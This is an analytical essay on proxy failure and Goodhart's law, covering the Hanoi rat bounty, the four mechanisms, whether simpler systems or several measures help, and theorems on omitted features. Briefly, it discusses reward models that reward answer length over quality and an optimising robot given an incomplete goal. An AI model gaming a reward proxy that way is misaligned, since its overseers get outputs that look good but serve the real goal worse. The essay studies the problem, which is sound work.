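# Can proxy failure be avoided? Selection by imperfect measures and the conditions under which it works

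## What proxy failure is and what "inevitable" could mean

Proxy failure occurs when a measure diverges from the goal it stands for because someone rewards or selects on the measure. For example, schools held accountable for their test scores drill pupils for the test, and the scores then become a worse measure of what the pupils know. Economists, educators, biologists and computer scientists have all described versions of the problem, mostly under separate names. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) brought these versions together under one term and vocabulary.

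John and colleagues open with a bounty on rats. In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi, afraid that bubonic plague would arrive from China, began paying for dead rats. The historian Michael Vann, who found the daily tallies in a French archive, says in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018) that the count was 500 on the first day and 700 on the second, and later passed 20,000 in a single day. City hall did not want thousands of carcasses, so officials asked for only the tails and paid about a cent for each. After about three months, they discovered live rats without tails outside the city. They then found farms where villagers bred rats for their tails, and a black market that supplied Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam. According to John and colleagues, people released the now worthless rats when the programme ended, and the rat population surged.

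The case contains the four roles in their vocabulary. A regulator is whatever pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting others, here the colonial government. The goal is the state of affairs that the regulator seeks, here fewer rats. Agents are the people, organisms or processes that the regulator rewards or selects, and a proxy is the output or trait of each agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal. Neither regulators nor agents need to be conscious. Agents need only have more than one way of producing the proxy, and "gaming" in this sense means raising the proxy by a route that does not serve the goal, whether or not anyone intends it. The same roles recur in very different settings:

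| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Rat catchers | Tails delivered |
| Schooling | Government, funders | Knowledge and skills | Teachers, schools | Test scores |
| Mate choice | Peahens | Fit mates | Peacocks | Plumage |
| Social media | Platform company | Entertainment, for instance | Videos and other content | Clicks, time on the platform |

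The problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Donald Campbell described the same effect in education and other social programmes at about the same time. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 critique of auditing in British universities.

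Someone who calls proxy failure inevitable might mean that regulators cannot do without proxies, that using a proxy always creates pressure for it to drift away from the goal, or that this drift always ends in failure. These claims need separate arguments. John and colleagues defend the first two, both with qualifications, but deny that failure must follow.

### Why regulators use proxies

A regulator that could observe its goal and reward it directly would not need a proxy. One obstacle is restricted legibility, where legibility means how easily people can observe, communicate and check a quantity. Hanoi could not continuously count its rats. Even with a perfect census, officials could not have paid catchers individually for a fall in the rat population, because the census would not have distinguished those who worked from those who stayed at home. But both catchers and officials could count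 dead rats.

Imperfect prediction is another obstacle. To capture a complicated goal perfectly, a proxy would have to reflect every consequence of everything the agents might do. Designing such a proxy would require a model that could compute any future state of the world. The officials who paid for tails, for example, did not foresee the farms.

John and colleagues also point to the need to choose. A regulator has to pick between options, and to pick consistently it must rank them: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Such a ranking amounts to placing every option on a single numerical scale, however many measurements go into the number. This argument is more conditional than the other two because it applies only to a regulator that wants its decisions to be consistent, a condition that matters for any scheme with several measures. On its own, it also shows only that the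 regulator ends up with one number, which would do no harm if the number tracked the goal exactly. Harm arises when a many-sided goal has to fit into a number that limited observation and limited foresight have already made incomplete.

The paper calls proxies "almost inevitable" in complex systems but allows that a perfect model may exist for very simple ones. Oliver Braganza, one of its authors, was blunter in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), where he called them "simply unavoidable" in practice, giving the example that nobody can look into students' heads.

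### Where the pressure comes from

An imperfect measure does little damage while nothing depends on it. According to John and colleagues, pressure toward failure arises when two conditions hold together. First, the proxy must have consequences for the agents, through reward or selection. Second, the system must be complex, in the sense that it contains many causal routes to the proxy that are at least partly independent of the goal. Many writers add that higher stakes for the agents increase the pressure.

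Their causal diagram sorts agents' possible actions by their effects on the goal and the proxy. Some actions advance the goal without changing the proxy. Blocking the rats' way into Hanoi's sewers, for example, would have reduced their numbers without yielding any tails. Others raise the proxy without advancing the goal, such as cutting off a rat's tail and letting the rat go. Still others, such as killing sewer rats, do both. The regulator pays for the proxy to encourage actions that do both. But the payment is the same however an agent raises the proxy, so agents move toward the easiest way, sometimes at the expense of useful work that the proxy doesn't measure.

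Suppose an hour of hunting yielded ten tails and an hour on a rat farm yielded thirty. A catcher interested only in income would switch from hunting to farming, and the official count would triple while the useful work stopped. Breeding also made the rat problem worse by adding rats. John and colleagues note that a full diagram of the Hanoi case would need another arrow, showing that raising the proxy directly harms the goal.

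Proxy failure does not require cunning. Even when agents are passive, random variation will eventually produce a trait or action that delivers the proxy with little effort, and selection will then favour it. Any measure reflects the limited circumstances its designers had in mind, so some correlations will break by chance as the world changes. But rewarding the proxy also steers the agents' search toward exactly those circumstances in which the correlation breaks. For example, paying for rat tails made it profitable to breed rats.

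The claim about complexity is the least secure part of the argument. John and colleagues propose that the more causally complex a system is, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal. Among their reasons are that complex systems have more ways to go wrong and produce more extreme outcomes, but they acknowledge that the hypothesis still needs rigorous testing. The pressure to bypass the goal also depends on how easy the bypasses are, not only on how many there are. A simple system with one easy bypass could create much more pressure than a complicated system in which every bypass takes more effort than honest work.

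### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which selection pressure can make a proxy fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Noise alone is enough to cause the regressional kind of proxy failure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the chosen players will tend to be less able than their height suggested. The size of the shortfall depends on the noise. If skill and luck contribute equally and independently to the spread of a test score, and both follow a bell curve, then candidates who score 20 points above average will on average be only 10 points above average in skill. A regulator that knows how noisy its measure is can adjust its expectations in advance, but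 this does not make the measure more accurate.

In the extremal mechanism, the proxy and the goal are correlated over the usual range but diverge outside it, which is where strong selection leads. Sweetness is an example, though John and colleagues discuss it in a different context. It guides animals well among the sugary foods with which taste evolved, but the artificial sweetener aspartame, which is about 200 times as sweet as sugar, gives people an intense sweet taste with few calories.

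The causal mechanism operates when a proxy and a goal are correlated but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from language model training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. A scoring program that learned to reward length would then select for longer answers without improving their quality.

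In the adversarial mechanism, agents with their own aims act on the proxy because the regulator uses it, as the rat farmers of Hanoi did.

John and colleagues sort the four cases into two groups. In the regressional and extremal cases, as usually described, the regulator's search moves into a region where the proxy is a worse guide, but nothing in the world changes. In the causal and adversarial cases, someone or something intervenes and changes the relation between proxy and goal. They add that the distinction becomes less clear once a regulator acts on a faulty inference, because its action has effects of its own.

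How much of proxy failure is inevitable depends on its type. A regulator who selects on a noisy measure will always see some regressional shortfall, so in this limited sense disappointment is close to unavoidable. Yet a team that drafts tall players still does better than one that drafts at random. Manipulation can do much more damage, and can even make a measure worthless or harmful, but it depends on agents having the means and the incentive, which vary from case to case.

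### From pressure to failure

John and colleagues write that the pressure "does not guarantee failure". They argue that the proxy diverges from the goal only where nothing counterbalances or constrains the pressure, and they list several things that might. Agents cannot fake some proxies, which biologists call index signals, because their causal link to the goal is so direct. In other cases, agents find ways to produce more of the proxy and the regulator responds by demanding more, so the numbers inflate but the proxy remains informative. A regulator may also be able to tolerate some loss of accuracy, particularly if a better measure would take more resources than it is worth. Selection may also act on the regulator itself, as when a firm with bad internal targets goes bankrupt.

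Failure is also a matter of degree. John and colleagues modelled the term "proxy failure" on "market failure", which does not imply that a market has stopped working. A proxy that carries high stakes may be almost certain to lose some accuracy and still be better than no proxy. A regulator usually needs to know whether it achieves more of its goal with the measure than without it. The Hanoi bounty was worse than no bounty if the rat population did surge at the end, but a school system may well be better off with somewhat inflated grades than with no grades.

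The claim that proxies fail when the pressure outweighs the constraints is hard to refute unless someone can measure the two separately before the outcome is known. John and colleagues concede that existing formal models belong to particular fields, that the relations among them are unclear, and that they do not know what a formal model of the general mechanism would look like. A regulator can get a reasonable idea from their account of how to intervene, for instance by simplifying the system or using several measures, but not of how much intervention would be enough.

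### Open and closed failure

The journal printed the article with 20 commentaries, and several commentators gave examples of measures that had served their purpose badly even though no one had gamed them. In reply, John and colleagues distinguished open failure, where the proxy was poor from the start for reasons unrelated to selecting on it, from closed failure, where the proxy became worse because the regulator selected on it. Their original definition covered only closed failure, and the term "proxy failure" without a qualifier is best kept for that.

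Open and closed failure call for opposite responses. One commentator, Szocik, objected to quotas as a measure against sexism, arguing in part that quotas in some Western power structures do nothing for millions of women elsewhere. John and colleagues class this as open failure. If a measure does not help where nobody applies it, the natural response is to apply it more widely. Teaching to the test is closed failure. Relying more heavily on the scores tends to make it worse, because teachers then have more reason to drill.

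A regulator that finds its proxy and its goal in disagreement therefore needs to know whether they agreed better before anything depended on the proxy, which it can't learn by comparing them at a single point in time. The classification can also depend on which goal is considered. Higgins and co-authors complained in another commentary that psychologists routinely accept test scores as valid without enough evidence. If the goal is to understand a psychological trait, this looks like open failure, since traits are hard to observe and the pursuit of understanding did not make the tests worse. If the goal is to communicate valid findings, it looks like closed failure, because competition for space in journals favours simple scores, and awkward questions about validity get left out.

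### Whose goal

The sharpest disagreement in the exchange also arose because proxy failure depends on the goal. John and colleagues had treated the peacock's tail as a possible case of proxy failure. Peahens prefer large tails as a sign of a healthy mate, but generations of such choices enlarge the tails until they may signal little about health or even damage it. Nonacs, a commentator, replied that this mistakes the peahen's goal. Her evolutionary goal is the reproductive success of her offspring, which depends on the tail because a son needs a fine tail to attract mates. On this view, a peahen who chooses the largest tail is choosing correctly, and the proxy has not failed.

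John and colleagues accept the argument as "completely valid" for the individual peahen, but respond by considering the whole population. They imagine a second population on a neighbouring island, where a predator catches any peacock with an above-average tail and so keeps tails from growing. Those birds would waste less energy on display and, other things being equal, would have greater average fitness. So what serves each peahen in competition with the others can leave the whole population worse off. They admit that "the good of the population" is a contentious goal to attribute to anything in nature. The two sides disagree mainly about whose goal should be the standard, and hardly at all about what happens to the birds.

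Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, holds that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on the more encompassing view that an observer adopts. This account fits addiction well, since the drug succeeds from the standpoint of the brain's dopamine system and fails from the standpoint of the person. John and colleagues object that it fits poorly when a company raises its profits by selling people things they would rather not crave. The market is the more encompassing system in that case, but individual customers' goals arguably should count for more.

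An observer can always find some goal by which a proxy has done well. In Hanoi, the rat bounty failed the colonial health authorities but provided an income for the villagers who farmed rats. A claim that a proxy has failed, or was bound to fail, is testable only if the person making it names the regulator and the goal before looking at the result.

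## The case for simpler systems and for several measures

If proxy failure depends on there being ways to improve the proxy without advancing the goal, a regulator might prevent it by simplifying the system to remove them. If agents can easily game one measure, a regulator might use several. John and colleagues and their commentators discuss both remedies, mostly through argument and example. The main objections are that simplifying a system can destroy things the goal depends on, and that several measures may amount to one larger measure.

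### Why complexity might matter

The case for simplification rests on a hypothesis from John and colleagues, not yet rigorously tested, that complexity makes the proxy diverge from the goal. One reason they give is that actions that raise only the proxy often seem to require fewer resources than actions that also serve the goal, and a system with more causal routes is more likely to contain at least one such action. Complex systems may also have more unstable and non-linear relations, and the resulting extremes could include an action that raises the proxy very efficiently but does catastrophic harm to the goal.

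The more routes a system has that bypass its goal, the more likely it is that at least one is easier than honest work. Suppose each route has a 5% chance of being easier, independently of the others. With 10 routes, the chance that at least one is easier is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 routes, it is about 92%. A regulator that closed 25 of the 50 at random would lower the chance only to about 72%, since agents need just one easy route. Closing the easiest routes first would help much more, but the regulator would have to know which they were.

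Complexity also hampers agents. John and colleagues note that agents, like regulators, are limited in what they can observe and predict, and someone who can't work out how a system behaves will find it harder to exploit. Simplifying the system may therefore help agents find the remaining loopholes while also helping the regulator close them.

A regulator can simplify in at least three ways: by narrowing what agents can do, by choosing a proxy with a tighter causal link to the goal, or by simplifying the whole system the agents work in.

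Regulators can restrict what agents do without changing the goal or the measure. Schools do this when they hold exams in supervised halls. In Hanoi, officials could have paid only hunters who worked under supervision in the sewers, which would have excluded the rat farms. Agents sometimes restrict themselves. John and colleagues mention athletes' organisations that ban doping. Such bans make sense because athletes compete for rank, and a drug that everyone takes changes the ranking little. But supervision costs money, and restrictions may block useful actions that nobody thought of. Each new rule also makes the system a little more complicated. John and colleagues describe a "proxy treadmill", in which agents game a proxy, the regulator revises it, and agents game the revision. They consider this one reason bureaucracies keep growing.

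Hanoi's officials chose a looser proxy when they paid for rat tails instead of carcasses, because a rat can survive losing its tail. But paying for carcasses would not have stopped the rat farms either, since a farmer can kill the rats he has bred. Neither proxy ensured that killing rats would reduce their number, which was the purpose of the bounty.

### Scientific forestry

Simplifying the whole system is the most ambitious option, and the best-known warning against it comes from forestry. The anthropologist James C. Scott describes the case in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about how governments reorganise nature and society to make them easier to administer. From the eighteenth century, German foresters began replacing mixed forests with same-age stands of a single species, often Norway spruce, to make timber revenue predictable. The new forests were much easier to count, manage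 and cut. The first crop was so profitable that foresters made little effort to return to mixed planting.

A rotation of spruce takes around 80 years, so the damage took about a century to become clear. Later generations of trees grew less well because the cycle that returned nutrients to the soil had broken down. Scott quotes an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce cut production by 20 to 30 percent.

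That figure compares later spruce with earlier spruce on the same ground, not with the mixed forest that spruce replaced. If the first plantation yielded 100 units of timber and later ones yielded 70 to 80, a mixed forest yielding 60 would still have been the worse source of timber, while one yielding 90 would have been better in the long run. Nearby villagers, who had used the old forest for grazing and other purposes, lost out whatever the timber yields were. Scott also links the worst cases to the German word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, but that word became famous for a different problem. The Environment & Society Portal's summary of a history by Martin Bemmann connects it with the debate over air pollution. Actual forests were also less uniform than the foresters' models.

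Even with these qualifications, the case is a problem for the argument that closing routes helps. The undergrowth, dead wood and other species that foresters removed had helped to keep the soil fertile, which later timber depended on. They were not ways of gaming the timber figures. The first crop could grow well on soil that the old forest had built up, so the yield looked excellent while the capacity to produce it declined. Soil fertility was an omitted feature, meaning one that mattered to the goal but that the proxy did not measure. To simplify safely, the foresters would have needed to know what each part of the forest contributed. A regulator who knew that much could probably also have designed a better proxy.

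### Simpler measures

A regulator can also simplify the measure itself. Higgins and co-authors, the commentators who criticised psychological testing, describe a trade-off between a measure's legibility and its fidelity, meaning how closely it follows what it stands for. They coined the term "proxy pruning" for discarding the evidence that is harder to communicate and keeping a simple score.

The main example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which researchers in many countries use to measure social understanding. They almost always add up the answers to its 36 items into one score. A single total makes sense if the items measure a single ability, but studies of several language versions found that this assumption fit the data poorly. A meta-analysis also found that in half of the samples, the answers agreed with one another less than psychologists conventionally require. Researchers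 still compare total scores between populations and draw conclusions about who has more social ability.

Professional guidelines ask psychologists to combine several kinds of evidence, including evidence from theory, that a test measures what it claims to. According to Higgins and co-authors, researchers tend to rely on the statistical properties of the scores and avoid the harder question of what the trait is. The test results show that the total score is unreliable as a general measure. They don't show how much of the problem arose because researchers favoured simplicity, since the trait may be hard to measure by any method. Still, making a proxy easier to use is risky, because nothing protects what the regulator leaves out once agents start to pursue the score.

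### When several measures amount to one

If one measure leaves too much out, the obvious response is to add others. Browning and Veit recommend this for animal welfare science, which long relied on signs of stress such as heart rate and hormone levels. Stress is only part of welfare, and the focus on it led researchers to overlook good experiences. Browning and Veit think a few carefully chosen measures, each covering a different aspect of welfare, could together remain stable, so researchers would not have to keep finding new ones. They give reasons for this view but do not present a test of it.

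The main theoretical objection is that consistent choices imply a single numerical scale, however many measures go into it. One such scale scores each option by the number of options ranked below it. If the regulator prefers A to B, everything below B is also below A, and so is B itself, so A has the higher score. The scores therefore reproduce the whole ranking. A committee that consistently weighs test scores, attendance and a survey of parents is acting as if it had a single formula, which agents can try to game even if nobody has written it down.

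The way a formula combines measures can itself influence what people do. John and colleagues give the journal impact factor, which averages a journal's citations over its articles, as an example of a combined measure that people still game. Kapeller and co-authors note that their short commentary would lower the impact factor of the journal that printed it if the database Web of Science counted it as a full article.

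The argument does not show that adding measures is useless. Suppose an hour of honest teaching adds one point to every measure, while an hour of tricks adds three points to one measure and nothing to the others. The regulator pays for the total:

| Number of measures | Points from an hour of honest teaching | Points from an hour of tricks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

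With four measures, an hour of honest teaching earns a school more points than an hour of tricks, even though the regulator still uses a single number. This works because honest teaching raises all the measures, while each trick raises only one. The extra measures would give little protection if a school could raise all four by, for example, turning away weaker pupils. Adding a measure that is very easy to game could even make matters worse. If tricks on a fifth measure earned six points an hour, a school would gain more from them than from honest teaching, which would earn five.

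The way a regulator combines its measures also matters. If it pays agents according to their lowest score, and they cannot game one of the measures, then gaming the others stops being profitable once the score on that measure is the lowest. But bad luck on a single measure can eliminate the reward for good work on all the rest.

In their response to the commentaries, John and colleagues agree that using more proxies makes it more likely that one proxy's weaknesses will offset another's, and that diversity can make failure less likely or slower. But they maintain that wherever choices are consistent, a single number underlies them, and that combining several measures does not remove the risk.

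### Giving up consistency

The single-number argument need not apply to a regulator that no longer requires consistent choices. John and colleagues see this as the more fundamental challenge in two of the commentaries.

*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, by Kurth-Nelson and co-authors, argues that a varied and changing population of proxies does less harm than a single one. Its first example is the brain, where separate circuits in the hypothalamus drive feeding, drinking and mating. Each of these aims is a rough proxy for evolutionary fitness, and together they approximate it better when balanced than when one takes over, as in addiction. The paper also argues that diversity depends on periods of separation, citing research in which groups solved problems better when members first worked alone and then combined their solutions.

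They add a thought experiment about a population of programs that play rock-paper-scissors against one another. If every program plays rock, one that always plays paper will take over, and scissors will then displace paper. The population can repeat this cycle forever without improving. In a varied population, no such simple strategy wins for long, so programs have to find something new.

These examples concern diversity of aims in one brain, of ideas in a group, and of strategies among competitors. Of these, the brain is most like a regulator that uses several measures. The research on groups suggests that people solve problems better after a period of isolation, but it does not show that isolation reduces gaming.

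In *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, Sacco (2024) argues that organisms continually readjust their internal targets as they trade off competing needs, a process biologists call allostasis. Economists traditionally describe people as maximising a single quantity, utility. Sacco wants their models to include several criteria, along with motives such as meaning, autonomy and connection with others. John and colleagues welcome the idea but note that he gives little detail on how it would prevent failures such as the sale of highly addictive products. They admit that the same is true of their own article.

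Balancing several needs can be consistent, however. Sacco himself describes allostasis as minimising long-term cumulative costs, which sounds like a single quantity. The body differs from a simple maximiser here because its needs have limits. A thirsty animal benefits from a litre of water but not from a hundred. A regulator could imitate this by capping each measure, for example by paying schools for attendance only up to 95%. The cap would remove the reward for extreme figures, and the regulator's choices would remain consistent.

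Real inconsistency has a price. Suppose a government ranks three schools on three measures and prefers one school to another whenever at least two of the measures favour it:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | A | B | C |
| Attendance | B | C | A |
| Parents' survey | C | A | B |

School A beats B on test scores and the survey. B beats C on test scores and attendance. But C beats A on attendance and the survey, so the preferences form a cycle and no single score can represent them.

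If the government has one grant to award and compares the schools in pairs, the result depends on the order. When A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. When B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. The school that sits out the first comparison always gets the grant, so schools would have good reason to lobby over the order. The government could also waste money if A already holds the grant and it moves whenever another school does better on two of the three measures. The grant would go to C, then to B, and then back to A, and the government would pay for the paperwork on all three transfers.

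Such cycles need not be common. If three measures each ranked three schools at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. Cycles become more likely as schools are added and less likely when the measures mostly agree, but measures that agree also add less information.

A regulator could avoid these cycles by drawing one measure at random each year, so that each year's ranking would be consistent. But a school that cared only about its average payment over many years would still have a single number to maximize, the average of its payments under the different measures. A random draw among three equally likely measures has the same effect on that school as giving each a weight of one third.

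Inconsistency may still be worth accepting. John and colleagues recognise that some goals do not fit on a single scale, especially when they involve many people's interests. A regulator that forces such a goal into a consistent ranking has already distorted it. They suggest changing proxies slowly enough for agents to do useful work on each but too quickly for them to learn to game it, and giving separate teams different proxies while limiting contact between them. They point to computer experiments in which learning programs with several independent aims coped better with changing environments, though they doubt that any arrangement will be best everywhere. Information leaks between teams, and agents have goals of their own.

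### Keeping the criteria unknown

A measure might also be harder to game if agents do not know it in advance. The evolutionary biologist David Haig argues in his commentary that people may strive harder for excellence when they do not know how their work will be judged, and that clear criteria encourage them to do only what the criteria require. Haig, who teaches at a university, describes students who press for detailed grading schemes, which then give them precise targets.

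Haig distinguishes between bonuses and job interviews. An employer offers a bonus to motivate good work before the evaluation, so employees need to know the general goal. But knowing exactly which measures count may distract them from it. In an interview, the employer is trying to predict later work, and a less able candidate may convincingly imitate the qualities the employer wants.

Haig also sees a serious disadvantage in vague criteria, which is that they shift opportunities for corruption from agents to the regulator, who can favour friends or discriminate against people and then appeal to personal judgement. A government that kept its criteria for school funding secret might reduce teaching to the test, but it might also create suspicion about where the money went. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because after several rounds of decisions agents can compare winners with losers and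 infer what the regulator values. Economists have built formal models of when hidden criteria help.

### Agents who know more than the regulator

Moldoveanu, a professor of management, gives a reason to doubt that any scheme will keep preventing agents from gaming it. A regulator hires an agent because the agent is better at some task, and that advantage also helps the agent game whatever measure the regulator chooses.

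One of his examples is a saleswoman who earns a quarterly commission of 10% on the first million dollars of sales, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. She expects to sell $4 million over the year. She earns $400,000 if she spreads the sales evenly ($100,000 a quarter), but $650,000 if she gets all the contracts to close in one quarter. The company then pays $250,000 more for the same sales, and its revenue becomes more erratic.

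The company could fix this problem by paying a flat percentage. But she could still exploit the rules on when a sale counts as revenue, or disparage her colleagues to win over their clients. Moldoveanu thinks that agents who see more and think faster than the regulator will usually find another way to exploit the system.

His second example shows why a cleverer contract may not help. Under some payment rules, a forecaster earns most by stating honest probabilities. These rules work if the employer and the forecaster agree on the list of possible events, but employers often hire an expert because they don't know what should be on that list. The expert can define events so broadly that they are almost certain to occur, and collect the reward for accurate but useless forecasts.

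Moldoveanu suggests that regulators hire former agents who know the tricks, pay agents partly in company shares, or bring in outside experts. He considers none of these completely safe, and thinks the system ultimately relies on agents' hope of becoming owners and regulators themselves. John and colleagues are sceptical because an ambitious employee first has to win promotion, which gives her a reason to game the measures as hard as she can early in her career.

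They also reply that proxy failure does not require sophisticated agents. Suppose no teacher ever changes how she teaches, but a school renews the contracts of those whose pupils score highest. Teachers who happen to drill for the test will stay, and others will leave. After some years the school will be full of teachers who drill, although nobody set out to game anything. Keeping the criteria secret would not prevent this, because selection works on what the teachers already do. A regulator more intelligent than the teachers would not prevent it either if it looked only at the scores. Moldoveanu's argument explains why clever agents are hard to control, but a regulator's proxy can also fail when agents are simple or passive.

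### Agents who share the goal

All of these problems would shrink if agents wanted what the regulator wants. Burns argues that a regulator may need better agreement about goals more than a better proxy. Paying for rat tails might have worked reasonably well in Hanoi if residents had cared as much as the officials did about getting rid of rats. He contrasts the Hanoi scheme with a rule that uses at most three yes-or-no questions to decide how to treat heart attack patients. The rule is crude, but doctors have no reason to manipulate it because they and the hospital both want patients to survive.

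How a regulator presents its demands may also affect whether people game them. Fernández-Dols describes an experiment in which people could misreport a coin toss to earn undeserved money. They cheated when the experimenter's instructions seemed arbitrarily imposed, but the cheating disappeared when the instructions were clear and the procedure was fair. The result suggests that some gaming is a reaction to how the regulator behaves, although a coin toss in a laboratory is very different from a career that depends on a score.

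John and colleagues think that employees who believe in a firm's purpose may also watch for loopholes and report them, but worry that proxies can weaken this motivation. A hospital that pays doctors for hitting targets implies that they would not otherwise try to help their patients, and doctors may resent the implication.

But there are many jobs that nobody would do for their own sake, and most agents outside human society have no motives that a regulator could appeal to. Selection can also remove the people who do have such motives. A teacher who cares about understanding and refuses to drill may have lower test scores than a colleague who drills all year. If the school dismisses teachers based on those scores, it will gradually lose the ones whose motivation it relied on.

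## Theorems about proxies that leave something out

Using several measures doesn't settle what happens to things that none of them covers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a model in which a person gives a robot an incomplete description of what she wants. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (2026), applies the model to proxies in general, such as test scores for education or step counts for health, and argues that the model's central condition should be replaced.

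### The model

A state of the world is a list of n numbers, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), one for each feature that matters. For a school, the features might be reading, arithmetic, curiosity and health. Each feature i has a minimum possible value, bᵢ. The goal, u(s), depends on all n features, while the proxy, û, depends on only some of them, the measured features. Both increase with every feature they depend on.

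A cost function c(s) represents limited resources and rises whenever any feature rises. A state is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0 and every feature is at or above its floor, and S is the set of feasible states. All the functions are continuous, so a small change in a feature makes only a small difference to the goal, the proxy and the cost. An agent starts from some state s₀ and changes it, by any path, until the proxy is as high as possible.

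This agent has no aims of its own and cannot fake a measurement, and the measurements contain no random error. Every increase it makes in the proxy is a real gain in something the regulator wants, so any harm comes from the resources it takes away from everything else.

### Why omitted features fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the agent settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value in that state. Suppose an omitted feature, say curiosity, were still above its lowest value. Lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, which does not depend on curiosity. The agent could then use those resources to increase a measured feature, say reading, which would raise the proxy. So the original state could not have maximized the proxy.

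Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The goal is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. The state (4, 2) uses all 20 units, since 16 + 4 = 20. If the regulator measures only x, the agent can cut y from 2 to 0, which frees 3 units and lets x rise to log₂ 19, or about 4.25. This raises the proxy by about 0.25 but lowers the goal by about 1.75.

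The proof depends on every feature competing for the same resources. An omitted feature is safer if it helps to produce a measured one. If hungry pupils do badly on tests, a school that wants high scores has a reason to feed them, even if nobody measures nutrition.

The proof holds even if the goal does not depend on the measured features. A regulator might care only about x but measure y because the two have usually risen together. If x and y compete for resources, maximizing y still drives x to its minimum. Neth suggests this is one reason correlations disappear when someone starts to optimize one of the correlated quantities.

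However, driving a feature to its floor is not always bad. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses as much of the limit of 5 as a unit of x but adds twice as much to the goal, so putting everything into y is best, and the agent does this. A proof that a proxy fails therefore needs a further condition under which neglecting the omitted features is bad.

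### The original condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a content platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the proxy included only revenue and engagement quality, the goal rose, levelled off and then fell. Every other pair also eventually left the goal lower than at the start.

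Their general result uses a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level v of the goal, the set of states satisfying c(s) ≤ 0 and u(s) ≥ v, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Roughly, any large enough change to the world either violates the constraint c(s) ≤ 0 or brings the goal below v. Under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the goal down to v or lower, however low v is, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

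Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to explain actual failures, because the outcome depends heavily on how low the features can go. In his two-feature example, which satisfies Compactness, maximizing x from the state (2, 2) raises the goal from 4 to 4.25. The agent would lower y further to increase x, but y has reached its minimum of 0. If y could fall to −10, x would end only slightly higher, at about 4.32, and the goal would drop to about −5.68. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a mildly useful proxy from a disastrous one.

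The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. If no state scores below zero, then all feasible states score at least zero, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once the floors are ignored. For example, the formula 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) maps Neth's goal, x + y, into the range between 0 and 1. It ranks all states exactly as x + y does, and maximizing x leads to the same poor state, but Compactness no longer holds. A condition for proxy failure should not depend on which of two formulas represents the same ranking.

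### Two balance conditions

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that the best feasible states contain more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature:

*For every s in S that maximizes u, there is an omitted feature k with sₖ > bₖ.*

Maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its floor, so Minimal Balance guarantees that the agent ends in a state worse than the best feasible one. That state may still be no worse than the one that would have resulted if the regulator had not intervened.

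Actual Balance provides that guarantee by bringing in the starting state. It requires that some omitted feature is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one:

*There is an omitted feature k that is above bₖ in s₀, and u(s₀) > u(s) for every s in S with sₖ = bₖ.*

Under Actual Balance, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. Neth gives the example of an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are each a little less significant. But if the papers became completely insignificant, no number of them would make up for it.

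In the two-feature example, the best feasible state divides the resources equally, with x and y both at log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and a total of about 6.64. Maximizing x gives a total of only 4.25, so Minimal Balance holds. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), where the total is 6 and the regulator loses 1.75. It fails from (2, 2), where the total is 4 and the regulator gains 0.25. With the same proxy and constraint, maximizing x can therefore do harm if the starting state is already good and help slightly if it is not.

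Neth measures these differences with two kinds of proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state where the agent ends up, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40. Actual proxy loss is the value of the starting state minus the value of the final one, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). If a regulator could measure and maximize the true goal, that would be better than using the proxy whenever it cost less than the ideal loss, measured in the same units.

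The balance conditions also require less information about value than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best, and Actual Balance only how states rank against the starting one. Neither requires quantifying how much better one state is than another, although the measures of loss do.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. The theorem establishes that the omitted features will end at their floors, and Actual Balance is the further assumption that this outcome is worse than the present. Whether the assumption holds for a particular school or hospital is an empirical question about how low the neglected features can go and how much they matter. A regulator can still use the condition to decide what to investigate.

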